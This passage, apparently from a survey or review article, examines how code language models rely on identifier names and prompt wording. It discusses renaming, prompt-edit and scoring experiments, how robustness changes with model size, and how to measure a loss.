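| Structure of the code | 87.92 | 76.40 | 95.79 |
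| Nothing (684 functions) | 96.78 | 99.12 | 99.10 |
| Inputs | 96.61 | 79.61 | 99.36 |
| Instructions | 97.08 | 76.17 | 99.42 |

GPT-5.2 scored 99% only with the published code, inputs and instructions together. It scored between 75 and 80% whatever changed, even when only the instructions did. The new instructions told the model to analyse types and values strictly and to give the error message if the program would crash, and one of the two worked examples showed a crash. Spiess and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 then predicted crashes that do not happen, but in only about 4% of the cases it had previously answered correctly, so most of the fall remains unexplained. Under the new instructions, it did about equally well on the original inputs (76.17%) and new ones (75.98%).

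The strict measure, which counts a program only if the model predicts the output for all ten new inputs, adds a detail. GPT-5.2 met it on 56.14% of programs, GPT-5 Nano on 82.75% and Gemini 3 Pro on 97.16%. A low figure is partly a matter of arithmetic, since ten chances to fail are worse than one. If GPT-5.2's errors had fallen at random, it would have got all ten right on only

$$0.7961^{10} \approx 10\%$$

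of programs. The actual figure is more than five times as high, so the errors were concentrated. GPT-5.2 handled some programs reliably and got others wrong again and again, which is what one would expect if it found certain programs too hard to work out in one step.

Memorisation would explain the 99%. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, and OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.2* lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, so the model may have seen the functions together with their outputs. A model that has memorised an answer alongside an exact piece of text might fail to recall it when any part of that text changes, even the instructions.

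The model's settings would explain the 76%. Spiess and colleagues used the default settings for all three commercial models, because developers often leave them alone, and they do not discuss reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* gives the default for GPT-5.2 as "none". The other two models reason by default. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives "high" as the default for Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) gives "medium" for the GPT-5 series, which includes Nano. So the comparison was probably between a large model that answered immediately and two models that reasoned first.

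The difference in settings would also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, beat a later flagship on every altered test. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it less prone to overfitting. That is possible, but the settings are a simpler explanation, and GPT-4's gain from writing out its steps showed how much reasoning matters in this task. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* also found that models did much better with reasoning turned on, although even the best setting's score fell from 93.0% to 77.0% on longer inputs.

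A lack of reasoning and memorisation together fit every row of the table, but neither is enough alone. A lack of reasoning does not explain a score of 99%, and memorisation does not explain how well a model does once its memory no longer helps. An unreported difference in settings could also have produced this pattern if it affected only the original run. Running GPT-5.2 on the original and renamed programs, with reasoning on and off, would distinguish between these possibilities. Until someone does this, the 23 points should not count as a measure of how much GPT-5.2 relies on names.

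### Whether the errors follow the name

A misleading name could shift a model's answers towards what the name suggests, or it could just make them less reliable. Either effect would lower accuracy, so Shen and colleagues designed a method called Face/Off to tell them apart. They replace the identifiers in one program with those of another, the donor, which they pick at random. The donor's function name replaces the original function name, its first parameter name replaces the original first parameter name, and so on. Because the donor has a known purpose, they can check whether the model's errors move towards it.

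In the most direct version of the test, the model sees a piece of code and has to choose between two descriptions, one of what the code does and one of what the donor did. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
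| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

The last three models lost almost no accuracy when placeholders replaced the names, so the code alone was enough for them to choose correctly. Donor names still lowered the same models' accuracy by 20 to 25 points, because the models followed the names in about a quarter of cases.

Donor names had a similar effect when the models had to finish a program. Shen and colleagues took functions from HumanEval, removed the plain-English description, and supplied only the first line and the beginning of the body. Placeholders lowered the scores of three of the four models by 1.6 to 4.3 points and raised DeepSeek-Coder-V2's by 3.2. Donor names lowered all four scores, by between 11.4 points (GPT-3.5-turbo) and 28.7 points (DeepSeek-Coder-V2). One function computed the mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance of the numbers in a list from their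 mean. GPT-3.5-turbo completed it correctly with placeholders. With names from the donor function `even_odd_count`, it wrote code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference, although the line just above had computed a mean.

With placeholders, the models could usually infer how a half-finished function should end from the code they had. This largely answers the objection that such code leaves the ending open, making the function's name a fair guide to the missing part. The models may have relied partly on memory of HumanEval, which is old and widely copied. If so, donor names also disrupted their recall, which placeholders had left intact.

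Renaming also lowers the scores of models that do not generate text. Code search tools convert programs and queries into lists of numbers and return the programs whose numbers are closest to the query's. The standard score is high when the right program appears near the top of the results. For CodeBERT, an early model of this kind, the score fell from 93.05 to 72.77 when placeholders replaced the original names, and to 37.06 when donor names did. GraphCodeBERT, which has the same architecture but also takes in how data flows through a program, scored somewhat higher after the same changes, at 79.81 and 45.82.

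Some names affect models' performance more than others. When Shen and colleagues changed a single identifier per program, the models' summaries worsened most if it was the function's name, although that name appeared only about once and parameters about three times. Names from outside the program, such as those of library functions, also mattered. Moving them away from where the code used them made the models another 2 to 4 points worse at judging whether a description fitted the code.

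All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and none of the text generators is a reasoning model. *When Names Disappear* used mostly newer and larger models, and misleading names lowered their scores by only 3 to 4 points on average. The tasks also differ. Predicting an output leads a model to work through the code step by step, as GPT-4o does in the paper's sample answer, while choosing between two descriptions encourages quick word matching. Abdelsalam and colleagues found much larger drops on output prediction, but they tested functions selected for being misleading. Misleading names plausibly do the most harm when a model answers without working through the code, but no experiment here varied both the names and whether the model worked through the code.

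To find out where the effect stops, Shen and colleagues added a control that asked the model for a variable's type (a list or a whole number, for example) in 317 cases where the surrounding code made it clear. They replaced the variable's name with a placeholder or a name that suggested a different type. Accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and no difference from the original names was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini did better with the conflicting names than with the placeholders. This supports the idea that strong local evidence outweighs a name. However, the control renamed only one variable, whereas the main tests changed every local name in the program, so the smaller change may explain part of the difference in results.

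### Warnings, retraining and a different request

Shen and colleagues tested whether warning models about misleading names would help. They told the models that someone might have altered the names and instructed them to replace every name with a placeholder before answering. They also tried showing the models examples of altered programs with correct summaries, and combined the two approaches. Several scores with donor names improved, while scores with the original names hardly changed. None of these methods made the summaries of misleadingly named code as good as those of the original code.

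For three small open models, they tried retraining instead, on code with the names replaced by placeholders. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores of the resulting summaries.

| Model | Training code | Original names | Donor names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.50 | 9.84 | 9.7 |
| CodeBERT | Placeholders | 18.49 | 13.83 | 4.7 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.64 | 11.69 | 11.0 |
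| CodeT5 | Placeholders | 20.85 | 14.95 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.22 | 12.31 | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Placeholders | 20.73 | 15.95 | 4.8 |

Retraining roughly halved the difference but lowered scores on normally named code by 1 to 2 points. Training on an equal mixture of original and placeholder code mostly preserved the normal scores but left a difference of 8 to 10 points. Shen and colleagues conclude only that the reliance on names persists under the remedies they tried. They did not train on misleading names, the most obvious remedy, because randomly chosen donors give a model no stable pattern to learn from. They also did not try reinforcement learning. As the shuffled programs showed, ROUGE-L is a poor measure of whether a summary is correct.

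Warnings also failed with a much more recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a setting where it appeared to understand the code (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*). Obfuscation makes a program hard to read without changing what it does, and deobfuscation is the attempt to restore a readable version. Guzmán Lorenzo wrote a JavaScript simulation in which objects push each other apart, but named the repulsion force `attraction` and the damping (which slows things down) `amplification`. An obfuscation tool then encoded the names in a table of strings, and Opus 4.6 had to restore the program.

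The model kept wrong names in all eight baseline runs on this simulation and in all five on a second program, which searched for the shortest path across a map. In 15 of 17 runs that Guzmán Lorenzo checked by hand, it wrote the wrong name in the code and the correct meaning in a comment or explanation, for example describing `attraction` as the strength of a repulsion force. Nine further runs included an instruction to check the names, and some of these prompts warned that the table might contain deliberately false entries, but the model kept the wrong names in all nine.

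Asking for a new implementation from scratch worked much better. When Guzmán Lorenzo did this, `attraction` appeared in one run out of five and `amplification` in none. In the path-finding program, all the wrong names disappeared. When asked to rewrite the code with correct names, the model used the correct names in all five runs but also kept `attraction` in four.

Opus 4.6 kept even implausible names, such as `combustion` for repulsion and `invoice` for an estimate of distance, so plausibility does not explain which names it kept. But when every name in the table came from engineering, the model replaced them all with suitable physics terms. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model may detect when the names as a whole belong to another field, and otherwise copy what it decodes.

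The model may have copied the decoded names because it took a request for deobfuscated code to mean the program as its author wrote it, and those names are the best available record of that. A request for a fresh version would then have left it free to choose other names. This explanation fits the correct comments but not the runs in which the prompt expressly asked for names that matched the mathematics. The results for ordinary readable code are mixed. In single exploratory trials the model corrected wrong names, but when fresh copies of it checked the restored code, they noticed the problem in two runs out of three and fully corrected it in none. One person designed the two programs, ran the tests and judged the comments while knowing which names were wrong, so the study is best taken as a demonstration that this copying can happen.

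### Names as legitimate evidence

The main objection to all these experiments is that they penalise sensible behaviour, since names are usually right and human readers rely on them too. Shen and colleagues cite research in which descriptive names helped programmers find defects faster. They also cite work on "beacons", familiar fragments that experienced programmers use to recognise what a program does. In that work, beacons in the wrong place led programmers to a wrong first interpretation. If people are misled in the same way, a model's failure on `compute_max` may show only that the experimenters chose a misleading name.

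Shen and colleagues accept most of this. They care about whether a reader revises a first impression when the code contradicts it. They present their renamed programs as a stress test, not an estimate of how often models fail in practice, and they do not claim that models differ in kind from people. They are concerned with reliability where names are poor or absent, as in decompiled programs, compressed web code or disguised malware.

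The strength of this objection depends on the task. It is strong for summaries, because a name can be the only record of what a program is for. It is much weaker for output prediction, because a function that computes a sum still returns the sum if it is named `max`. It is also weak where models did well with placeholders and badly with donor names, because their placeholder results show that they could do the task without help from names.

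Shen and colleagues call the effect "lexical overemphasis", which implies that there is a proper amount of emphasis, and that is harder to defend. None of the renaming experiments gave the same tasks to programmers, so nobody knows how many programmers would have chosen the donor's description. Professionals also do not usually have to decide from the text alone. They consult documentation and run the code, and Shen and colleagues withheld both from the models to isolate the effect of names. Calling `compute_max([3, 5, 4])` once and getting 12 would have shown that the name was wrong.

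## Changing how the task is worded

A model is oversensitive if rewording a task makes it fail even though the meaning is the same, and insensitive if it gives the old answer after the meaning has changed. Each edited prompt below tests for one of these failures, with results for the list `[2, -3, 4]`.

| Prompt | Correct result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "Return the largest sum of any run of consecutive numbers." | 4 | |
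| Same meaning: "Find the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum, and return that sum." | 4 | Oversensitive: the program is wrong, though the original prompt produced a correct one |
| Changed meaning: "Return the smallest sum of any run of consecutive numbers." | −3 | Insensitive: the program still returns 4 |

A model that ignored the description and relied on a function name such as `max_run_sum` would score perfectly on the paraphrase and fail on the reversal, so the same pass rate can be a good sign in one test and a bad sign in another.

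### Deleting the description and reversing it

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, edited 50 programming problems from the interview-practice site LeetCode. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and three reasoning models (o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking turned on, and Gemini 2.5 Pro). One series of edits deleted more and more of the description. Another changed one word at a time to alter the task, such as "max" to "min". They tested the first three models on each edit twice, once with the original function name and once with it replaced by the neutral name `solved`. The reasoning models were tested only with the neutral name.

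In this study, a pass always means that the program passed the tests for the original problem. A pass after a deletion therefore means that the model reconstructed a task the prompt no longer fully described, and a pass after a reversal usually means that it solved the wrong task.

With 90% of the description deleted and the function name kept, the median pass rate was above 85%, about the same as with the full description. With the name masked, it was 65%. Only the three non-reasoning models were tested this way. The paper is inconsistent about how much text was deleted. Its method section describes deleting 10% of the remaining words at each step, which would leave about 35% of the description after ten steps, not 10%.

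The models probably passed more through memory than through understanding. LeetCode solutions are widely available online, and the renaming experiments had already suggested that names help models recall published answers. Even the masked prompts kept the parameters and LeetCode's usual class name, `Solution`. A human programmer would ask for the missing information, but the instructions required the models to answer in code.

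*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect of familiarity. The researchers added typos and synonyms to old LeetCode problems, new LeetCode problems and tasks of their own, and measured how much the resulting programs differed from those generated from the clean prompts. The programs changed least on the old problems and most on the researchers' own tasks. But the researchers did not check whether the programs were correct, and on their own tasks even repeated runs of the same clean prompt gave noticeably different code.

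When a one-word edit changed the task, the median pass rate on the original tests was 46% with the original function name and 34% with the name masked. The masked figure is the better measure of insensitivity to the edit. If the function is still named for the maximum but the description asks for the minimum, a model could reasonably follow either. Both figures are approximate because Claude Sonnet 4 chose the new words, and some of its changes may have left the original tests valid. A program that failed those tests did not necessarily solve the new task either, since 8 to 15% of problems went unsolved even without an edit. The reasoning models were no more sensitive to the edits than the others. They passed the original tests 1.6 points more often, which is not a significant difference.

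A third series replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones. In one problem, which asks how many segments of "non-space characters" a string contains, "characters" eventually became "phonemes". All six models kept splitting the string at its spaces. Ismailov and Asanova count this as a failure to adapt, but a string of text does not record phonemes, so it is hard to say what a better program would have done.

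The function name helped the models by about 20 points when the description was missing, but made them about 12 points more likely to solve the old task when the description had changed.

### A hundred versions of the same instructions

A benchmark's prompt template is the set of instructions, headings and markers that surrounds every problem. In *Re-Evaluating Code LLM Benchmarks Under Semantic Mutation*, Pan, Hu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the templates without changing the problems. They used eight tasks from three benchmarks: CRUXEval's input prediction and output prediction, five tasks that involved writing tests, and one that involved deciding whether a Java function contained a defect.

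For each task, they split the template into parts and had GPT-4o make small changes, such as paraphrasing a sentence, changing "Question" to "question" or replacing one kind of bracket with another. They rejected paraphrases that an automatic similarity measure rated too far from the original, then checked the rest by hand. This gave them 100 templates per task, including the original, and they tested ten open models of 6.7 to 34 billion parameters on these. Because the meaning stays the same, a higher score is always better here, and a difference in scores between templates is a sign of oversensitivity unless it is due to chance.

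Some tiny wording changes had large effects. Changing "Your test method should begin with:" to "Initiate your test method with:" lowered CodeLlama-13B's score on one test-writing task from 0.78 to 0.46, but raised Mistral-7B's from 0.50 to 0.55. In 39% of the 80 combinations of model and task, the best template beat the original by more than 10% of the original score.

That figure exaggerates the usual effect, because the best of 100 scores is partly luck. The largest gains on test writing, up to 166%, came from only two models. On output prediction, which had 800 problems while most tasks had 100, the best template improved scores by 2 to 13%. Gains on defect detection ranged from 8 to 42%, but that task has only two possible answers, and three of the models scored between 43% and 49% with the original template. Those scores are close to what guessing would produce, so a new template may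 only have changed which answer these models gave more often.

Pan and colleagues also report that in 24% of the combinations, the original template's score was more than one standard deviation from the average of all 100. This isn't evidence of large variation, because if the scores followed a bell curve, a template picked at random would be that far from the average about 32% of the time, however narrow the curve was.

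Changing the template mostly preserved the ranking of the ten models. Pan and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template puts the models in the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. W was between 0.83 and 0.94 on seven tasks and 0.30 on defect detection. Agreement was often lower within a model family, where the models are closer in ability. For the three CodeLlama models, W was 0.61 and 0.49 on two of the test-writing tasks and 0.01 on defect detection. The templates that worked best for one model were also of little use in predicting which would work best for another. Two models' lists of the ten best templates overlapped by 5 to 12% on average, compared with about 5% for random lists.

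Pan and colleagues ran a smaller check on GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini and a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, with ten templates per task. On six of the eight tasks, no template raised any of these models' scores by more than about 4%, although the researchers had favoured templates that strongly affected the other models. However, using only ten templates also made it less likely that one would score unusually well by chance.

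### Short and long descriptions

HumanEval descriptions average 231 characters, so changing one word can remove the only statement of a requirement. LiveCodeBench problems repeat much of their information across a description, a list of constraints, input and output rules, and worked examples. Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, tested whether this repetition protects models from changes in wording.

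GPT-5-mini edited all of HumanEval and 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench in three ways. One edit made the wording vaguer, for example by changing "sort" to "arrange", and gave functions and parameters less informative names. Another removed a single requirement, and the third added typos and formatting errors. Ten models, from CodeLlama-7B to GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, attempted each version once. The table shows the average change in pass@1, in percentage points.

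| Edit | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typos and formatting errors | about −1 | −0.4 |

A pass again means that the program passed the original tests. This is a reasonable standard for vaguer wording and typos. But when a requirement has been removed, a program can meet every requirement left in the prompt and still fail the tests, and a program that passes may rely on a guess about the missing one. The 11.8-point loss is therefore not a clean measure of oversensitivity.

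Akli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the structure of the prompt and that earlier studies, which used short descriptions, overestimated how fragile code models are, but their counts for individual problems support a weaker conclusion. With vaguer wording, the average model failed 43 LiveCodeBench problems it had previously solved and solved 41 it had previously failed. On HumanEval, it failed about 20 it had previously solved and solved 8 it had previously failed. The new failures were about 17% of the problems originally solved on LiveCodeBench and 16% on HumanEval.

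With the longer descriptions, the models were evidently no less likely to lose a correct solution when the wording was vaguer. The net change on LiveCodeBench was close to zero because the models had initially failed about three quarters of its problems, which left far more that they could newly solve. When a requirement was missing, the models lost 15% of their solved problems on LiveCodeBench and 20% on HumanEval, so repetition may have helped a little there.

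Many of these gains and losses could be chance, since any edit may change whether a borderline program is correct. Akli and colleagues suggest another reason for the gains, that some words in the original prompts are misleading. In a contest problem about exchanging currencies between countries, a model worked backwards through the list and got 3 instead of 5. When "currency" became "resource", it worked forwards and got the right answer. They think the financial language had led the model to the wrong method.

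To show that such gains are not random, they point to problems that at least two models solved only after the edit, 69 for vaguer wording and 27 for a missing requirement. But if each model had gained as many problems as it did at random, there would have been about 58 and 31. Individual explanations like the one about currency may still be right, but agreement between models adds little support for them.

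Part of the loss on HumanEval came from changing the function names. Making the descriptions vaguer but keeping the function names barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's score, which went from 95.7% to 96.3%. Changing the function names as well lowered it to 89.0%. The share of the loss due to the names varied between models, and larger models did not consistently lose less.

LiveCodeBench problems are harder as well as longer, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of difficulty and repetition. *Micro Operational Robustness of LLMs on Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2026) estimated the smallest change in a description that would make a model's program wrong. The four older models it tested were less robust on more complex tasks and on advanced topics such as multi-threading. If difficulty makes models more fragile, the repetition in LiveCodeBench's descriptions may have partly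 offset this.

### Missing information and loose vocabulary

Beginners who ask a model for code often leave out requirements and use imprecise terms. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2025) investigated which does more harm. They analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw the first line of a function and a few tests, then described the function for a model to write. A prompt passes if the model's program passes all the tests.

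To test the effect of vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues took 953 of the prompts and marked every reference to 12 concepts, such as lists, strings, loops and returning a value. They then replaced the term for one concept at a time with another term that students use, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. For example, "Convert the input into integers" became "Convert the input into whole numbers". They tried 65 substitutions and compared the pass rates of GPT-4o mini and two Llama 3.1 models before and after each.

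Most substitutions made little or no difference, and replacing loose terms with standard ones brought no reliable improvement. Some of the clearest losses came from words that mean something else to a programmer. All three models did worse when "set", a different data type, replaced "list", and when "print" or "display" replaced "return". In these cases, the models were probably following the new word, as they should.

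To study missing information, experts listed the facts a model would need for each of 33 tasks and checked which of them each prompt contained. In a task about adding up a grocery bill, one such fact was that the function rounds the total to two decimal places. Students' final prompts that contained all the facts succeeded 90% of the time with the version of Codex the students had used, compared with 29% for those missing at least one fact. With GPT-4o, the figures were 86% and 46%.

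The evidence about information is weaker than the evidence about vocabulary. Lucchetti and colleagues changed the vocabulary themselves, but they only observed which facts students included. Students who include every fact may also write better prompts in other ways, and easy tasks may have fewer facts to leave out. The experts also based their lists of facts partly on what successful prompts contained, so some of the correlation between including those facts and succeeding comes from how the lists were made.

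Akli and colleagues' edits come closer to the experiment missing here. On HumanEval, removing one requirement hurt performance more than vaguer wording and names combined, and far more than typos. *From Failing to Passing* (2026) cites earlier work in which ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete descriptions lowered pass@1 by 20 to 40%.

A result for larger programs is harder to reconcile with the others. *Toward Functional and Non-Functional Evaluation of Application-Level Code Generation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's average functional score on 38 application-building tasks was 0.418 with the original requirements, 0.497 with clarified ones and 0.492 with ones that were only paraphrased. Clarifying the text was hardly better than paraphrasing it, so the original requirements may already have contained what the model needed. With 38 tasks and three runs of each, the differences may also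 be partly noise.

Models needed only a fraction of the text on LeetCode, but missing information can matter a great deal when they can't get it from somewhere else. A model can remember the missing rules of a famous problem, but not how a particular teacher wants a grocery bill rounded. Some of the students' incomplete prompts also succeeded because the names in the function's first line supplied the missing fact.

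### Whether the scoring is to blame

A model can give a correct answer in a form that the scoring program does not recognise. If a new wording makes such answers more common, the score falls even though the model solves the task as well as before.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested this objection on seven models and six question-answering benchmarks, with 12 templates per benchmark. They compared conventional scoring with scoring by a judge, a second language model that decided whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the judge scored the answers, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge's decisions also agreed closely with those of three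 human annotators.

On multiple-choice questions, the experiment changed how the model answered as well as how it was scored. The conventional method compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, while the judge scores an answer that the model has written out. Although the averages were stable, correctness still depended on the template for about a quarter of the questions. According to the annotators, the answers under all 12 templates were either all correct or all wrong for only 73% of them.

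On the mathematics benchmark MATH, scores varied little even without a judge, because the scoring program recognises different ways of writing the same expression. Code benchmarks are similar, since tests accept any program that behaves correctly. But a code benchmark's scoring program first has to find the code in the model's reply, and the code has to read its input in the expected format.

Both steps could have affected the coding studies. Pan and colleagues altered the tags and separators that scoring programs use to find an answer. They inspected samples and fixed the few extraction errors they found, but counted a wrong tag as the model's mistake. Akli and colleagues examined 54 LiveCodeBench problems that Claude Sonnet 4 solved only after the researchers removed a requirement. In 21 of them, the model's original program used a sound method but read the input in the wrong format. Those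 programs are useless as written, but the model had not misunderstood the problem.

More recently, *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined a cybersecurity benchmark whose scoring program reads only the last line of a reply. Ten models answered the same questions with no examples, with four examples, and with instructions to reason step by step. The choice of prompt changed a model's score by a median of 7 points and by as much as 40. On another benchmark, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the options and 45.7% when it wrote out its answers. Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% by the first method and 85.9% by the second.

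The three kinds of prompt also changed what the models wrote, so the 40 points cannot all be attributed to scoring. Scoring the same replies with both a strict and a lenient extraction program would isolate the effect of scoring, but none of the coding studies discussed here reports doing this.

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separated the worked examples in a prompt. GPT-4o's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?". The fall could be this large because many answers came back in a form the scoring didn't expect. But in a separate task, they found that good separators directed more of a model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples, so scoring may not be the whole explanation.

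Scoring is less likely to explain a drop in accuracy when the edit changes the question but not the instructions for answering. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested typos, spacing errors and similar changes on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The most damaging of these edits lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The most damaging paraphrase lowered it by 0.4 and 5.7 points respectively. These figures are on the high side because they come from the worst edit of each kind in a single run. In Akli and colleagues' coding tests, typos and formatting errors left Claude Sonnet 4's score unchanged on HumanEval and lowered it by 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench.

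## Comparing smaller and larger models

Several studies have compared smaller and larger models from the same family, and their results conflict on whether size helps. Some of the conflict arises because the same scores can look like an improvement or a decline depending on how researchers calculate the drop in performance.

### Swapped function names

The most pessimistic result is from Miceli-Barone and colleagues, who found that some larger models did worse than smaller ones on the test with swapped built-in functions such as `len` and `print`. In December 2022 they downloaded 559 Python projects from GitHub and randomly picked 1,000 functions, each with a plain-English description and at least two built-in functions in its body. For each function, they swapped two of the built-ins. A model got the function right if it assigned a higher probability to a body with the two names exchanged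 to match the swap than to the original body.

Every model given this form of the test got every function wrong. The models came from OpenAI (GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex), Meta (OPT), Salesforce (CodeGen) and Google (FLAN-T5).

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so the inverse scaling showed up in the loss, which measures how strongly a model preferred the wrong body. If *L* is the log-odds of the corrected body against the original, the loss on one function is

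$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-L}\right)$$

When *L* is far below zero, the loss is almost exactly −*L*, so a higher loss means that the evidence from the swap line fell further short of the prior. The table shows the correlation between loss and model size, both on logarithmic scales. A correlation near 1 means that the loss rose steadily as the models grew.

| Model family | Correlation of loss with size | Trend |
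|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.97 | Worse at every step up in size |
| OPT | 0.94 | Worse with size, with some exceptions |
| InstructGPT | 0.94 | Worse with size, with some exceptions |
| CodeGen, several languages | 0.46 | Mostly flat |
| CodeGen, extra Python training | 0.10 | Mostly flat |
| FLAN-T5 | 0.01 | Unclear |
| Codex | −1.00 | Better with size, but only two sizes |

These correlations are based on very few points. GPT-3 came in four sizes, and four losses in random order would rise with every increase in size one time in 24. The Codex correlation tells us nothing by itself because it is based on only two points, which always lie on a line.

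The kind of training mattered too. The CodeGen models with extra Python training did worse than the models they started from, and the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did worse than plain GPT-3. The Python result fits the log-odds account, because ordinary Python strengthens the convention and contains few swap lines.

The makers of the chat models did not release the probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues instead showed each model both versions of a program and asked which was correct. Anthropic's Claude and Claude Instant chose the correct version 10 to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so the models were following the usual meaning of the names. In a few longer conversations, GPT-4 still did not find the solution when the researchers hinted at it.

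Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that, among the models available by early 2023, those trained mainly on text grew more confident in the wrong answer as they got larger, and those trained on code did not clearly improve. They saw a possible improvement at the largest code model they tested, which the log-odds account also allows for. They concluded that scaling alone would not give models a deep understanding of code, which is a broader claim than their data support. They tested no reasoning models, so the experiment is a poor guide to how current models would handle the swap.

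The newer models did better in another test from the same period. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) tested four models on 40 beginner problems and on versions with reformatted or edited descriptions. CodeGen and Codex were sensitive to superficial changes, and random variable names significantly lowered the share of problems Codex solved. ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model descended from Codex, each performed almost the same across several versions of the descriptions. Yet text-davinci-003 was one of two models that did worse on the name swap than the GPT-3 model of the same size. OpenAI's later training apparently helped with changes to problem descriptions but not with swapped names, so a model can become more robust to one kind of change without becoming more robust to the other.

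### Rewritten programs and false comments

In *CODECRASH*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested more recent models on output prediction, using the 800 functions of CRUXEval and 479 LiveCodeBench questions drawn from 85 of people's LeetCode submissions. After removing the comments and standardising the layout, they changed the programs in seven ways and ran each result to check that it still worked. Some of the changes added false comments or hints written by GPT-4o. The comments plainly contradicted the code, while the hints were plausible but wrong claims about its behaviour, for example that a function returns 12 when it returns −1.

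The table gives the average loss for 17 models that had to answer at once, without writing out any steps.

| Change | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Placeholders instead of names | 4.6 |
| Conditions rewritten in a roundabout way | 1.6 |
| Useless code added | 6.5 |
| All three together | 14.0 |
| False comments | 13.5 |
| False statements in added `print` lines | 13.3 |
| A false hint | 11.1 |

The placeholders lowered scores by only 2.4 points on CRUXEval, compared with 8.2 points on LiveCodeBench. CRUXEval already calls every function `f`, so the placeholders removed less information there, while LiveCodeBench keeps LeetCode's descriptive names.

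Lam and colleagues concluded that larger models are substantially more robust. They measured relative loss, the share of its original score that a model loses, and averaged it over four of the changes, giving the three rewrites together half the weight. Meta's Llama 3.1 models lost 23.0% at 8 billion parameters, 20.4% at 70 billion and 15.8% at 405 billion. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models lost 37.9% at 7 billion and 23.3% at 72 billion. Google's Gemini models were the exception, as the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 21.8% and the smaller 1.5 Flash lost 18.1%.

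### Three ways to measure a loss

The Llama 3.1 comparison comes closest here to isolating the effect of scale, because Meta released the three sizes as one family. These are the models' CRUXEval scores before and after applying all three rewrites together.

| | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 35.96% | 56.08% | 63.54% |
| Score after rewriting | 27.42% | 45.08% | 51.04% |
| Points lost | 8.54 | 11.00 | 12.50 |
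| Relative loss | 23.7% | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| Odds of a right answer multiplied by | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The loss in percentage points grows with model size, while the relative loss falls between the first two models and then stays level. A third measure is the change in the odds, meaning the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Rewriting reduced the largest model's odds from 1.74 (63.54/36.46) to 1.04 (51.04/48.96). The ratio of the new odds to the old is 0.60, the lowest of the three models, so the largest model had the largest loss by this measure.

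The relative loss and the odds give different results because the relative loss depends only on correct answers, while the odds depend on both correct and wrong answers. A model that starts with a high score has few errors, so losing a small share of its correct answers can increase its errors by a large proportion. Rewriting increased wrong answers by 13% for the 8B model, 25% for the 70B model and 34% for the 405B model.

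Which measure is fair depends on how the rewriting harms a model's performance. If it makes a model fail on, say, one in five of the questions it could otherwise answer, two equally fragile models will have the same relative loss, even if one starts with twice the score. If it instead weakens the model's grounds for the right answer by a fixed amount on every question, as in the log-odds account, equally fragile models will have roughly the same change in odds. We can't tell from the Llama scores alone which description is more accurate. The drop in percentage points is enough for someone who only wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect from messy code.

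Chance also limits what can be concluded from three models. If rewriting changed the outcome on a quarter of the 800 questions, sometimes for the better, each model's loss would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. The 4-point difference between the smallest and largest Llama could then easily be due to chance, as could the difference between 0.67 and 0.60.

Results from other model families do not settle the question. This table compares a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, again with all three rewrites together. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the sizes of their models.

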